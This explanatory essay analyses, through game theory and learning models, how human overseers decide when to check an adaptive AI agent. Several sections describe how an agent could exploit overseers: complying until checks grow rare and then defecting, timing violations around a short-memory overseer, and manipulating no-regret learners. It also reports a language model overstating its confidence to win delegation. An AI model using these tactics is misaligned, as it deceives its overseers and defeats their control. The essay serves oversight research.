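# Can human overseers learn when to intervene against an AI agent that adapts to them?

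## Overseeing an AI agent as a repeated game

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or buying things. Often a person, the overseer, can either check some of those actions before they take effect or let them pass. Checking takes time and attention, but an unchecked action may do harm. The overseer can face this choice hundreds of times in a working day. Their intervention policy is the rule they use to make it, whether or not they could put that rule into words.

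If the agent behaves the same way whatever the overseer does, the overseer only has to estimate how often it goes wrong. An adaptive agent changes its behaviour in response to what the overseer has done. Its developer may train it further on records of which actions people blocked, or it may carry notes from one session to the next. Each check then affects the agent's later actions as well as the current one. The overseer and agent co-adapt, meaning that each learns while the other's behaviour is also changing. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is the usual tool for describing this interaction.

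### When a check is worth its cost

If an agent does not adapt to its overseer, a check is worth making when the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss the harm would cause, exceeds the loss from checking. If checking loses the overseer 1 point and harm would lose 5, the overseer should check whenever the probability of harm is above 20%. Calibrated intervention means following this rule and adjusting when the probability changes. An overseer who rightly stopped checking when the probability of harm was 5% should start again if it rises to 40%.

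*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises the definitions of complacency in automation research as monitoring an automated system less often than some normative rate, with failures as a result. For a machine with a steady failure rate, the threshold provides the norm.

A forecaster has calibrated confidence when the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration is a property of beliefs rather than decisions, but good decisions require it. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) describes an agent that turns clinical questions into database queries and may withhold a doubtful answer. The threshold for withholding follows from the payoffs, but it is optimal only if the probabilities are calibrated, so the designers calibrate them first. Writers on trust in automation make a similar distinction. *Cognitive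 transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* separates how well a person's trust matches a system's capability from reliance, the act of depending on the system.

Good predictions do not guarantee good interventions. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicts whether an agent is about to fail. The critic separated failing runs from successful ones very well. When its estimated probability of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, undoing actions reduced one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5%, even after the researchers had corrected the critic's overconfidence, because the interruptions ruined runs that would have succeeded. If an intervention rescues a share r of failing runs and ruins a share d of good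 ones, it helps only when the agent's failure rate exceeds d/(r + d). On a household-robot simulation, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the threshold was about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention helped a little. The critic was still some way from perfectly calibrated, so the experiment is not a clean test of calibrated confidence. But Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would have added only 4 to 8 percentage points. An overseer deciding whether to check an agent therefore has to consider the harm that botched corrections would do.

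### A worked inspection game

When the agent adapts and its interests conflict with the overseer's, the standard model is the inspection game, in which the agent chooses whether to comply and the overseer chooses whether to check. Suppose that a check always stops a violation, and that the overseer loses 1 whenever it checks and 5 from an unchecked violation. The agent gains 1 from an unchecked violation, loses 3 if it is caught, and gets 0 if it complies.

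| | Overseer checks | Overseer lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | overseer −1, agent 0 | overseer 0, agent 0 |
| Agent violates | overseer −1, agent −3 | overseer −5, agent +1 |

An AI agent can "gain" in this game without having an inner life. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of game to a language model that solves problems and another that audits the answers. It uses "incentive" only to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely.

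No pair of fixed choices is stable in this game. If the agent always violates, the overseer does better by checking. If the overseer always checks, the agent does better by complying. The overseer then has no reason to keep checking, and once the checks stop, the agent does better by violating again. The only equilibrium is therefore a mixed one, a pair of choice probabilities where neither player gains by changing only its own.

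Let x be the probability that the agent violates. A check lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 whatever the agent does, and letting the action pass lowers it by 5x on average. The overseer should therefore always check if 5x is greater than 1 and never check if it is smaller. The overseer has reason to mix checking with letting actions pass only when 5x = 1, so x = 20%.

Let y be the probability that the overseer checks. A violation earns the agent 1 with probability 1 − y and loses it 3 with probability y, for an average of 1 − 4y. Compliance earns 0. The agent is willing to randomize between violating and complying only when both earn the same on average, so 1 − 4y = 0 and y = 25%.

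The overseer and the agent choose independently, so a violation goes unchecked in 0.20 × 0.75 = 15% of rounds. The overseer loses an average of 1 per round, the same as if it checked every round. The agent's average payoff is zero.

The overseer's costs determine how often the agent violates, and the agent's payoffs determine how often the overseer checks. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the general form for police and citizens: the crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch, and neither the gain from crime nor the punishment affects it. They trace the game to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who used it to illustrate the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather, which doesn't respond to what one does. An overseer who asks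 only how likely the agent is to misbehave makes this mistake, because the answer depends on how often the overseer checks.

The 25% checking rate is hard to learn from experience. When the agent commits violations 20% of the time, the overseer does equally well by checking 5% of the time or 90%, so neither the threshold rule nor the overseer's own payoffs give a reason to choose 25%. That rate matters only because of how the agent later responds if the overseer departs from it.

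Real checks also miss some violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models inspections that catch the offender only some of the time. If a check in the worked game catches and stops 80% of violations, the same algebra gives a violation rate of 25% and a checking rate of about 31%. Violations then get through in nearly 19% of rounds, up from 15%.

### Heavier penalties, fewer checks

If the agent's loss rises from 3 to 9 and nothing else changes, a violation earns 1 − 10y on average, so the equilibrium checking rate falls to 10%. The violation rate stays at 20% because the overseer's costs have not changed. Unchecked violations therefore rise from 15% of rounds to 18%.

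Just after the penalty rises, the overseer still checks a quarter of the time. The agent would lose 1.5 on average by violating, so it complies. The overseer then finds nothing and checks less. Once checking drops below 10%, the agent gains from violating again. Lowering the equilibrium violation rate requires changing the overseer's payoffs. If each check takes half as much from the overseer's payoff, the rate also halves, to 10%. Agarwal and colleagues find the same pattern in their solver and auditor, where a larger penalty on the solver weakens the auditor's reason to audit.

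This result depends on the assumptions that the penalty does not enter the overseer's own payoffs and that both sides have reached equilibrium. In laboratory inspection games, as Agarwal and colleagues note, offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. Ishikawa and Fontanari found another exception by simulating 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy peers with higher payoffs. Crime nearly always died out when penalties were either very high or barely larger than the gain from crime, and intermediate penalties worked worst. This happened because random fluctuations can remove a behaviour from a finite population, and pure imitation cannot bring it back. An AI agent that keeps trying new actions could bring it back, so this exception probably carries over badly to a single overseer and a single agent.

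Commitment makes a bigger difference. Suppose the overseer fixes a checking rate of 26% and keeps to it whatever happens. Game theorists call the overseer the leader and the agent, which chooses its best response to the fixed policy, the follower. At this rate the agent loses a little on average by violating, so it complies, and the overseer loses 0.26 per round instead of the 1 they lose in equilibrium. With the heavier penalty, a rate of 11% is enough, so penalties do help an overseer who can commit. But the overseer then has to keep checking at the same rate even though no check finds a violation.

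### When both sides want the same checks

The assumption that the overseer and the agent are in conflict may be false. Suppose instead that harm lowers each side's payoff by 5 and a check lowers it by 1. Most actions carry a 2% chance of harm, an expected loss of 0.1, so neither side wants a check. A few carry a 60% chance, an expected loss of 3, so both sides want one. Both do best if the agent flags the risky actions and the overseer checks the ones it flags. They can still fail to coordinate, which benefits neither side, because the agent has no reason to raise flags if the overseer ignores them, and the overseer has nothing to check if the agent raises none.

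This version is a potential game. Each player's gain from changing strategy equals the change in one shared function, here the common payoff, so every self-interested improvement raises that function and the improvements must eventually stop. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) bases its model of human control on this property. The inspection game is not a potential game. If play starts with a violation and no check, and the players take turns improving their positions, the overseer gains 4 by checking, the agent gains 3 by complying, the overseer gains 1 by no longer checking, and the agent gains 1 by violating again. The players are then back at their original strategies, where a shared function would have to be 9 higher than it was at the start, which is impossible.

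An overseer may find it hard to tell which game they are in, because even in the conflict version the agent complies four times out of five at equilibrium.

### Speed, cycles and advantage

Play would stay at the equilibrium once it got there, but we can't tell from the equilibrium alone whether a person and a learning machine would reach it. To judge that, we examine each kind of evidence for three things: how fast people learn, whether play settles or cycles, and who gains when one side learns faster than the other.

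If the agent switches from constant compliance to constant violation, an overseer that is slow to learn this loses 5 in each round it fails to react, instead of the 1 it would lose by checking. Over a ten-round delay, it loses 40 more than if it had responded immediately.

Play may not settle at the equilibrium. In the replicator equation, a standard model of gradual adaptation, a choice becomes more common in proportion to its payoff advantage. In the inspection game, violations then rise while checking is below 25%, and checking rises while violations are above 20%, so both rates cycle around the equilibrium without reaching it. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that the averages over a full cycle equal the equilibrium rates. Long-run averages can therefore look like equilibrium play even though the overseer spends long stretches checking too much or too little. Faster reactions by the inspectors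 do not stop the cycles. When inspectors adapt far faster than citizens, checking jumps between nearly 100% and nearly 0%. With the payoffs used here, if violations start at 50%, the violation rate would swing between 50% and just under 4%.

An agent can also gain by exploiting a difference in speed between itself and the overseer. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) treat trust as reduced monitoring: a player checks every round until the partner has a good enough record, then checks only occasionally. They test this strategy against one that cooperates until the checks become less frequent and then defects for good. If the overseer in the worked game starts checking only 10% of rounds, such an agent gets away with an average of nine violations before it is first caught. It gains 9 and loses 3 to the penalty, while the overseer loses 45. At a checking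 rate of 25%, it would get away with an average of three, and the penalty would cancel the gain.

Spot checks can still be worthwhile. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) finds that they beat constant checking when each check lowers the checker's payoff enough, and that they do best in long interactions of moderate importance. The players in both models are fixed strategies that spread or die out according to their payoffs. A person who notices the first bad outcome might react sooner than the strategy allows, or might explain it away.

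The evidence on how people behave comes from learning models fitted to laboratory games, experiments in which people play each other or a learning machine, and studies of people supervising real AI agents. Most of this evidence is only indirect, because no known experiment has had people oversee an agent that learns from their checks.

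## What mathematical models assume about the overseer

Mathematical models represent the overseer as a rule for making choices, so a theorem about good oversight applies to a person only to the extent that the person behaves like that rule. Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game models oversight as a problem that the agent and the overseer share. It includes both a theorem and experiments, which makes it a good case for examining how much it matters that a rule has replaced the person.

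### The Oversight Game

In Overman and Bayati's model, a small policy is added on top of an already trained agent, which is left unchanged. At each step, the agent proposes an action and the policy chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask" (defer to the overseer). At the same time, the overseer chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". If the choices are "ask" and "oversee", the overseer can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

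The overseer therefore cannot stop an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, and to isolate what would lead an agent to defer. Their overseer is weaker than the one in the inspection game, who can choose to check any action.

In the main version, both players receive the same reward. It includes a large penalty for each unsafe action that goes ahead and a small penalty for each request and each act of overseeing. It excludes the agent's original task reward because a designer may not know it.

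The central theorem needs the game to be a potential game over many steps. Here the shared function, Φ, tracks each player's value, meaning the expected total of future rewards with later ones discounted. Each value then splits into Φ and a remainder that depends only on the other player's policy:

agent's value = Φ + A(overseer's policy)

overseer's value = Φ + H(agent's policy)

Suppose the agent switches from asking to playing in one situation, and nothing else changes. The local alignment theorem states that if the switch does not lower the agent's value, it does not lower the overseer's either. The overseer's policy stays the same, so A does too, and any gain in the agent's value equals the rise in Φ. The overseer's value changes by the same amount plus any change in H. Overman and Bayati assume that H does not fall when the agent asks less often, so the overseer's value does not fall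 either.

That last assumption, called the ask-burden assumption, rules out an overseer who benefits privately from being asked. A person might well benefit, for instance by staying alert or learning how the agent works.

When the two rewards are identical, A and H are both zero, and the theorem says only that players with the same payoffs agree on what counts as an improvement. The hard part is then getting a real person and a real agent into such a game, which Overman and Bayati treat as a specification for whoever designs the interface. They also show that if the rewards differ slightly, with each player's private share at most κ per step and a discount factor of γ, a switch that benefits the agent can make the overseer lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). In a variant of their first experiment, κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, so the bound permits a loss of 200, which is four times the penalty for a violation.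 The bound therefore does not explain why the experiment went well.

### Two tests with a simulated overseer

In the first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal on a 10-by-12 grid without lava, then put lava in three places along its usual route. The simulated overseer could detect lava but had no information about the route to the goal, so it corrected the agent with a random move that avoided immediate danger. The penalty was 50 for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations. The agent's rate of asking and the overseer's rate of overseeing both started at about half of all steps and ended at 28.2%. In a variant, the penalty for overseeing was ten times the penalty for asking. The agent then asked at about 40% of steps, the overseer oversaw at about 32%, and violations still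 fell to zero.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios adapted from ToolEmu, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools such as email or payment services. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to let party guests in through a smart lock from 8 p.m. but forgets to give an end time. The agent and the overseer were copies of one language model with about 30 billion parameters, each with its own small set of trainable weights. A risky step had a fixed probability of doing harm, but did none if the agent asked and the overseer oversaw. Each request and each act of overseeing deducted 3 points. In the smart-lock task, overseeing only the two risky steps earns about 21 points on average, while never overseeing loses 32 and overseeing everything loses 18.

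After training, the agent asked at more than 99% of risky steps and the overseer oversaw at more than 99% of them. At safe steps the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. The "human" in these results was a trained language model, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work. The model had the advantage of a prompt that told it to oversee when an action was risky or could cause harm. Early in training, the agent already asked and the overseer already oversaw at about 85% of risky steps and 40–50% of safe ones, so much of what they learned was to do so less often at safe steps. Oversight also never failed in these results, whereas a person can look at a bad action and approve it.

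The players also had a great deal of practice. Each gridworld iteration contained 32 crossings, so reaching zero violations took up to 80,000 crossings. Each crossing takes at least 20 moves, so that is more than a million decisions. The language models trained on at most 200 batches of 16 tasks with about ten steps each, or about 32,000 decisions per player. A person making 300 decisions per working day would need more than 100 days to make that many.

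Laboratory sessions are much shorter. In the inspection game in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), each participant plays a single block of 150 trials, as the employee rather than the inspector. We can't infer from the training counts how long a person would take to learn. The gridworld players had to discover that lava was bad, which a person already knows, and even the language models needed only about 50 batches, or 800 tasks, to bring both rates at risky steps close to 100%. But a proof that learners eventually converge is little help in predicting what happens in 150 rounds.

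### Requests that nobody answers

Independent learners in a potential game are bound to approach some equilibrium, but the Oversight Game has bad ones. In one, the overseer always trusts and the agent always plays, walking straight through the lava. Neither gains by changing alone, because the agent would lose reward by making requests that the overseer ignores, and the overseer would lose reward by giving attention that has no effect. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe equilibrium with the least possible oversight exists, but in that proof they consider only deviations that keep play safe.

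Learners avoid the bad equilibrium if the overseer responds often enough at the start. At the edge of the lava, a request that lowers the payoff by 0.1 and could avert a loss of 50 is worth making if the overseer heeds more than about one request in 500. For the missing end time on the smart lock, the threshold is about one in ten. The simulated players started far above both thresholds. A person who habitually approves requests without reading them might start below these thresholds, and an agent that learns from this person would learn to stop asking.

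*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows that even an attentive overseer can end up ignoring requests. Its model keeps the four choices and the shared reward but gives each side information the other lacks. The agent knows how good its proposal is, and the overseer knows how much the possible outcomes matter to her.

Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grasp from a top shelf. The robot has detected a failing bracket that the floor operator cannot see. The grasp is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and the operator puts the probability of a hazard at 30%. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she lets the robot proceed. She would stop it only if she put the probability above 430/1,270, or about 34%. Tong calls this overseer myopic because she applies her prior belief to the current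 round and would learn nothing from the robot's decision to ask. The robot can predict that a request would carry a penalty of 100 and change nothing, so it does not ask, and the hazardous grasp goes ahead.

The operator has correctly applied the threshold rule for calibrated intervention to the information she has. But she and the robot have no understanding that it asks only when it has found a hazard. If they did, a request would tell her that the shelf is unsafe, and she would stop the grasp. The robot assigns a 50% probability to this operator being someone who would want it stopped. Even at that probability, the understanding would add 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 points a round compared with never asking. It would add points whenever the probability is above 100/840, or about 12%, however unlikely the operator thought a hazard was.

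The operator can also learn from outcomes over repeated rounds. In the warehouse, she can learn about the shelf from a single hazardous grasp. It causes a visible accident 90% of the time, which never happens with a sound shelf. The only other outcome is a normal pick. That is twice as likely with a bad shelf as with a sound one, so even a normal pick raises her probability that the shelf is bad from 30% to 46%.

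The operator takes far longer to learn when hazards rarely lead to accidents. Tong bounds the average wait using the distance between her belief and her threshold and the evidence that an average round supplies. If her belief starts at 5%, her threshold is still 34%, and accidents follow 4% of hazardous grasps and 2% of sound ones, the average wait is between about 290 and 370 rounds. These bounds assume that she applies Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, without error.

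The robot can shorten the wait by asking, even though it expects the operator to ignore the first request. If she knows that it asks only about hazards, she will stop the next grasp. This works less well if the agent also asks about harmless steps. In the tool-use experiment, which had about four safe steps for every risky one, the agent asked at 3.9% of safe steps, so roughly six in seven requests concerned a real risk. In the worst of the ten training runs, it asked at 19% of safe steps, and only slightly more than half of its requests concerned a real risk.

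### Overseers facing other interests

Tong's robot has the same objective as the operator. The agent in *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) instead earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. Before each task, the agent reports high or low confidence, and the user either delegates the task or does it herself. She sees how well the agent performs only when she delegates. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-period game. A user who believed every report would attribute a failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate its confidence without harming its reputation for honesty.

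They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculated that this eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% came from information missing from the reports, and even a perfectly strategic user could not have recovered that part. An overseer who relies on the agent's own reports to estimate the probability of harm can therefore apply the threshold rule correctly and still intervene at the wrong times.

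*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a population of users and a population of AI developers. Each user follows one of five strategies, including adopting a system unchecked, checking it every round, and checking only occasionally after a run of good results. The strategies spread by imitation or trial and error. In the long run, users widely adopt safe systems, widely adopt unsafe systems, or reject unsafe systems. Wide adoption of safe systems requires a penalty that exceeds the extra cost of safety, and a checking cost low enough that users keep making some checks. Heavier penalties work better here than in the inspection game because a developer whose unsafe system is adopted incurs the penalty whether or not the user checks, so the deterrent remains when checking declines.

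*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) assumes a user who is less of an optimiser, and who keeps to one level of checking while the results seem good enough and changes it only when errors become too frequent. Hila argues that many such users, each acting sensibly, can together lower shared standards of accuracy and then find it hard to raise them again. The description is plausible, but it is theoretical and does not measure how many errors people tolerate before they change how much they check.

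### Why play settles in one game and circles in another

One very simple kind of learner shifts its choice probability a little after each round in the direction that would raise its average payoff, and shifts it further when the gain is larger. In a potential game, each such shift raises Φ, so play converges if the steps are small, even when one player learns much faster than the other.

In the inspection game the same learners chase each other. Let x be the violation rate and y the checking rate, and let a and b be the step sizes of the agent and the overseer. With the payoffs of the worked game, each round brings

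change in x = a(1 − 4y)

change in y = b(5x − 1)

Both changes are zero only at the equilibrium. The squared distance from it, with suitable weights, is

D = 5b(x − 0.20)² + 4a(y − 0.25)²

When the steps are tiny, the agent's and the overseer's effects on D cancel, so D stays constant and play cycles as it does under the replicator equation. With larger steps, D grows by a factor of 1 + 20ab each round, so play spirals outward until one of the rates reaches 0% or 100%.

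If both step sizes are 0.01, one orbit takes about 140 rounds, nearly all of a 150-trial session. An experimenter who watched only the first 40 rounds might see checking rise steadily and conclude that the overseer was learning to supervise well, but checking would fall back over the next 70 rounds.

Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude that the mixed equilibrium between their solver and auditor does not, in general, attract play. Other learning rules can behave better. For example, if both players are continually pulled back toward trying each option, the orbits shrink, although the pull also shifts the point where play settles.

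Differences in speed change the shape of the orbit. If the agent's steps are 100 times larger than the overseer's, the checking rate swings only about a ninth as far as the violation rate. To the agent, a very slow overseer looks almost like one with a fixed policy.

### Who leads and who follows

A player can gain by committing to a fixed policy, as the overseer does by checking 26% of rounds in the worked inspection game. But the agent can also commit first. If it holds its violation rate at 19%, an overseer who lets everything pass loses an average of 5 × 0.19 = 0.95 per round. An overseer who checks loses 1 per round, so the overseer does best by never checking.

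| | Violation rate | Checking rate | Overseer's loss per round | Agent's gain per round | Unchecked violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer leads | 0% | 26% | 0.26 | 0 | 0% |
| Mixed equilibrium | 20% | 25% | 1.00 | 0 | 15% |
| Agent leads | 19% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.19 | 19% |

When the agent leads, the overseer's average loss is slightly lower than at the mixed equilibrium, but more violations get through. An overseer who looked only at their average loss would see a small improvement.

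Being slow need not hurt the overseer. An agent that adapts quickly but looks only at its immediate payoff will adjust to an overseer who checks at a steady rate, and the overseer gets the leader's result without having to outthink the agent. But the overseer does badly if that rate is too low. At 24%, a violation pays slightly more than compliance, so the agent always violates and the overseer loses 0.24 + 0.76 × 5 = 4.04. An overseer who does not know the agent's payoffs exactly would be wise to check at a rate well above the threshold.

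An agent would learn very slowly from the lowest checking rate that deters violations in theory, which is another reason to leave a margin. At a checking rate of 26%, the agent loses only 0.04 per violation on average, while each single violation brings it either +1 or −3. It would take about 7,700 violations for the average loss to stand out from chance by the usual two standard errors, and about three quarters of those violations would go unchecked. At a checking rate of 50%, the average loss is 1, and 16 violations are enough.

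An experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the leader is an algorithm, gives some support to slow leadership. Their controller sets the rewards for a solver that writes code and an auditor that looks for bugs. It holds each set of rewards fixed while the two models train before considering a change. Over 80 such cycles, the share of samples in which the solver gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The best alternative, which used fixed rewards, ended at 59.8%. When the researchers varied the schedule, changing the rewards less often, with longer training in between, worked better than changing them more often with shorter training. Each method was trained only once, and the controller could rewrite the rewards of both models, which few human overseers can do.

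If the overseer's checking rate stays fixed above 25%, an agent gains nothing by planning ahead, because every violation still loses on average. But if the overseer gradually checks less after clean rounds, the agent can gain in the same way as the late defectors that Perret and colleagues modelled.

### Which learners can be exploited

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a game between a learner and an optimizer that knows the learner's rule for learning and plans accordingly. The learner is "no-regret", meaning that over a long game its average payoff is almost as good as that of the best single choice it could have repeated throughout.

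Under mild conditions, an optimizer can provably secure almost the leader's payoff against any no-regret learner. It doesn't have to announce its policy. It can keep playing the leader's policy, adjusted slightly so that the desired response is clearly the learner's best one, until the learner adopts that response. In the worked game, an overseer could hold their average loss close to 0.25 a round against a no-regret agent, and an agent could gain about 0.20 a round from a no-regret overseer.

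In the long run, an optimizer can gain no more than the leader's payoff if the two payoffs always add up to the same total, if the learner has only two choices, or if the learner meets a stricter standard known as no swap regret. An overseer who can only check or let pass has two choices, so if they learn without regret, the agent's long-run gain cannot exceed 0.20 a round. The overseer's loss cannot stay above 1 a round either, because checking every time would have meant a loss of exactly 1. But an agent that leads can keep the overseer's loss near 1 indefinitely, although the overseer would have lost only a quarter as much by leading.

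These are long-run guarantees. Under a textbook bound for multiplicative weights, a common no-regret algorithm, an overseer in the worked game may score up to 36 points less than the best fixed choice over 150 rounds, or 0.24 points a round. Over 15,000 rounds, the bound falls to 0.024 points a round.

A no-regret learner can do worse when it has three choices. Deng and colleagues consider mean-based learners, which favour whichever choice has the highest total payoff so far, as many standard algorithms do. In their example, the optimizer chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first.

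| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. As an open leader it cannot profit from this, because a learner that expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Mid, so the leader's payoff is 0. Against a mean-based learner, the optimizer plays Top for the first half of the game. Left does slightly better than the other options, and Mid's total payoff falls by 1 each round. The optimizer then plays Bottom for the rest of the game. Mid is now the learner's best reply in every round, but its total is so low that it takes the whole second half to recover. Left soon falls behind Right as well, so the learner switches to Right and stays there. The optimizer earns nothing in the first half and about 2 a round in the second, for an average of 1.

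The learner ends with roughly 0, about what it would have earned as a follower. It could have earned 1 more point in each round where it played Right by playing Mid instead. Swap regret measures this kind of loss, and a learner that keeps it low cannot be exploited this way. A real overseer often has more than two options, such as approving, skimming, testing or blocking. If they judge each option by its lifetime record, an agent could in principle make the option that would work best later look bad early on.

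Later work shows that the stricter standard is necessary as well as sufficient. According to *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), for any learner without low swap regret there is some game in which an optimizer does substantially better than the leader's payoff. The proof constructs a worst case, a game in which the optimizer has 2^N choices when the learner has N, and doesn't show that such games are likely. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) confirms that learners without swap regret are safe in the long run, but the optimizer's extra gain may shrink to zero very slowly. In one example, the leader's payoff is 0 and the optimizer can gain the learner's average regret divided by a small constant. If the constant is 0.01, an average regret of 0.005 lets the optimizer earn half a point a round. Learners need even stronger protection in games with private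 information, such as Tong's, or with several moves in sequence.

The overseer's guarantee as a leader weakens when there are several agents. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) contains a game with one optimizer and two no-regret learners in which the optimizer receives strictly less than the leader's payoff. An overseer of several adaptive agents cannot assume that a policy that would discipline each agent alone will also discipline the group.

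None of these theorems covers an overseer who remembers only the last few rounds. Suppose an overseer checks once after each violation that got through, then goes back to trusting. Because this overseer reacts at once to every failure, the checks are easy to predict, and an agent that violates every other round is never caught. The agent gains an average of 0.5 a round, compared with the 0.20 it could get by leading against a no-regret overseer. The overseer loses an average of 3 a round, three times what they would lose by checking every action.

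## Models of human learning and how they are fitted

How badly an adaptive agent can exploit a person depends partly on how long the person remembers earlier rounds and what they learn from each one. Researchers can't observe either directly, so they write down a learning rule with a few adjustable parameters, then look for the values that best reproduce the choices people made in laboratory games.

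### Learning from payoffs and learning about the agent

In reinforcement learning, people repeat whatever has paid well. Each option has a propensity, which is a running total of the payoffs it has brought:

new propensity = φ × old propensity + payoff (for the option the person chose)

new propensity = φ × old propensity (for any other option)

The memory parameter φ lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the propensities do not fade. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing an option is its propensity divided by the sum of all the options' propensities.

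Totals of this kind cannot use negative payoffs, so this example adds 5 to each of the overseer's payoffs in the worked inspection game. A check then earns 4, letting a safe action pass earns 5, and letting a violation pass earns 0. Because a check always earns 4, it would have the same effect on an overseer who learned this way whether or not it found a violation. An unchecked violation would add nothing to either propensity, so the odds of checking would stay the same. The overseer would come to check more only because, over many rounds, checks earned more than trust did.

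The rule is crude but predicts quite well. Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, collected every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, and added one of their own. They predicted play in each experiment using parameters estimated from the others. A reinforcement model with only one parameter predicted play better than equilibrium did, and adding forgetting improved the predictions further. The inspection game also has only a mixed equilibrium.

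Fictitious play is a rule for learning about the opponent. The overseer keeps an estimate x̂ of how often the agent violates, and chooses whatever would be best if the estimate were true. After each observation,

new x̂ = old x̂ + w × (V − old x̂)

where V is 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. In the original version, x̂ is the plain average of everything seen so far, so the weight w shrinks as the record grows. In weighted fictitious play, w stays roughly constant and older observations fade. Either way, a violation raises the estimate equally whether a check caught it or it got through.

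### Experience-weighted attraction

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, combined the two rules. In their model, EWA, each option j has an attraction A_j, and an experience weight N counts the rounds so far, with older rounds counting for less. After round t,

N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1

A_j(t) = [φN(t − 1)A_j(t − 1) + w_j(t)π_j(t)] / N(t)

Here π_j(t) is the payoff that option j brought in round t, or would have brought. The weight w_j(t) is 1 for the option the person chose and δ for every other option. A logit rule turns attractions into the probability of choosing each option in the next round:

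P_j(t + 1) = exp(λA_j(t)) / Σ_k exp(λA_k(t))

If δ and ρ are both 0, the model is reinforcement learning with accumulating payoffs. If δ is 1 and ρ equals φ, each option's attraction is the payoff that a weighted fictitious player would expect from it.

The weight on forgone payoffs, δ, determines how much an overseer learns from a successful check. An overseer who catches a violation receives −1 and learns that letting the action pass would have brought −5. Compared with a compliant action, a violation that gets through shifts the overseer 5 points toward checking, before averaging, while a caught violation shifts them only 5δ points. At δ = 0.5, the overseer needs two caught violations to learn as much as from one that gets through.

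The sensitivity λ determines how closely choices follow attractions. If a fictitious player estimates a violation rate of zero, checking has an attraction of −1 and letting pass has an attraction of 0. An overseer with these attractions checks less than 1% of actions when λ = 5, but 27% when λ = 1, which is just enough to deter violations in the worked game. An overseer whose choices follow attractions less closely may therefore be better protected against an adaptive agent.

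The parameter ρ determines whether attractions are averages or totals. When ρ equals φ, they are averages, as in the last example. When ρ is 0, they accumulate, and with φ = 0.9 they end up ten times as large. After a long run of good results, the overseer with λ = 1 then checks a flawless agent only about once in 22,000 rounds. The starting values, N(0) and A_j(0), represent what the overseer believed before the first round and how firmly. For a fictitious player with perfect memory, N(0) = 80 is equivalent to starting with 80 rounds of experience.

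Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of each of three experimental datasets and tested the predictions on the rest. The weight on forgone payoffs was around 0.5, the memory parameter was between about 0.8 and 1, and ρ varied from 0 to φ. EWA generally did better than either pure reinforcement or pure belief learning, although belief learning sometimes did better in games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

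The memory value φ is easier to understand as a half-life, the number of rounds after which an observation counts half as much as a new one. The half-life is ln 0.5 / ln φ, or about 3.1 rounds when φ is 0.8 and 6.6 rounds when it is 0.9. When φ is 1, observations never lose weight. The estimates therefore range from people who largely forget what happened ten rounds ago to people who forget nothing. They come from laboratory games, and nobody has shown that people who supervise AI agents fall in the same range.

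### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose an agent has complied so far and then starts violating in half of all rounds. The overseer should respond once their estimate passes 20%, the threshold in the worked game. If each new observation has weight w, the estimate after n observations of the new behavior averages 0.5 × [1 − (1 − w)^n]. Once EWA with averaged attractions reaches its steady state, w is 1 − φ, so a memory of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.1.

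| | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 | Plain average after 80 clean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations until the estimate averages over 20% | 5 | 2 | 54 |
| Rounds needed if only a quarter of rounds are informative | about 20 | about 8 | about 216 |
| Extra loss if the overseer sees every outcome but trusts until then | 7.5 | 3 | 81 |

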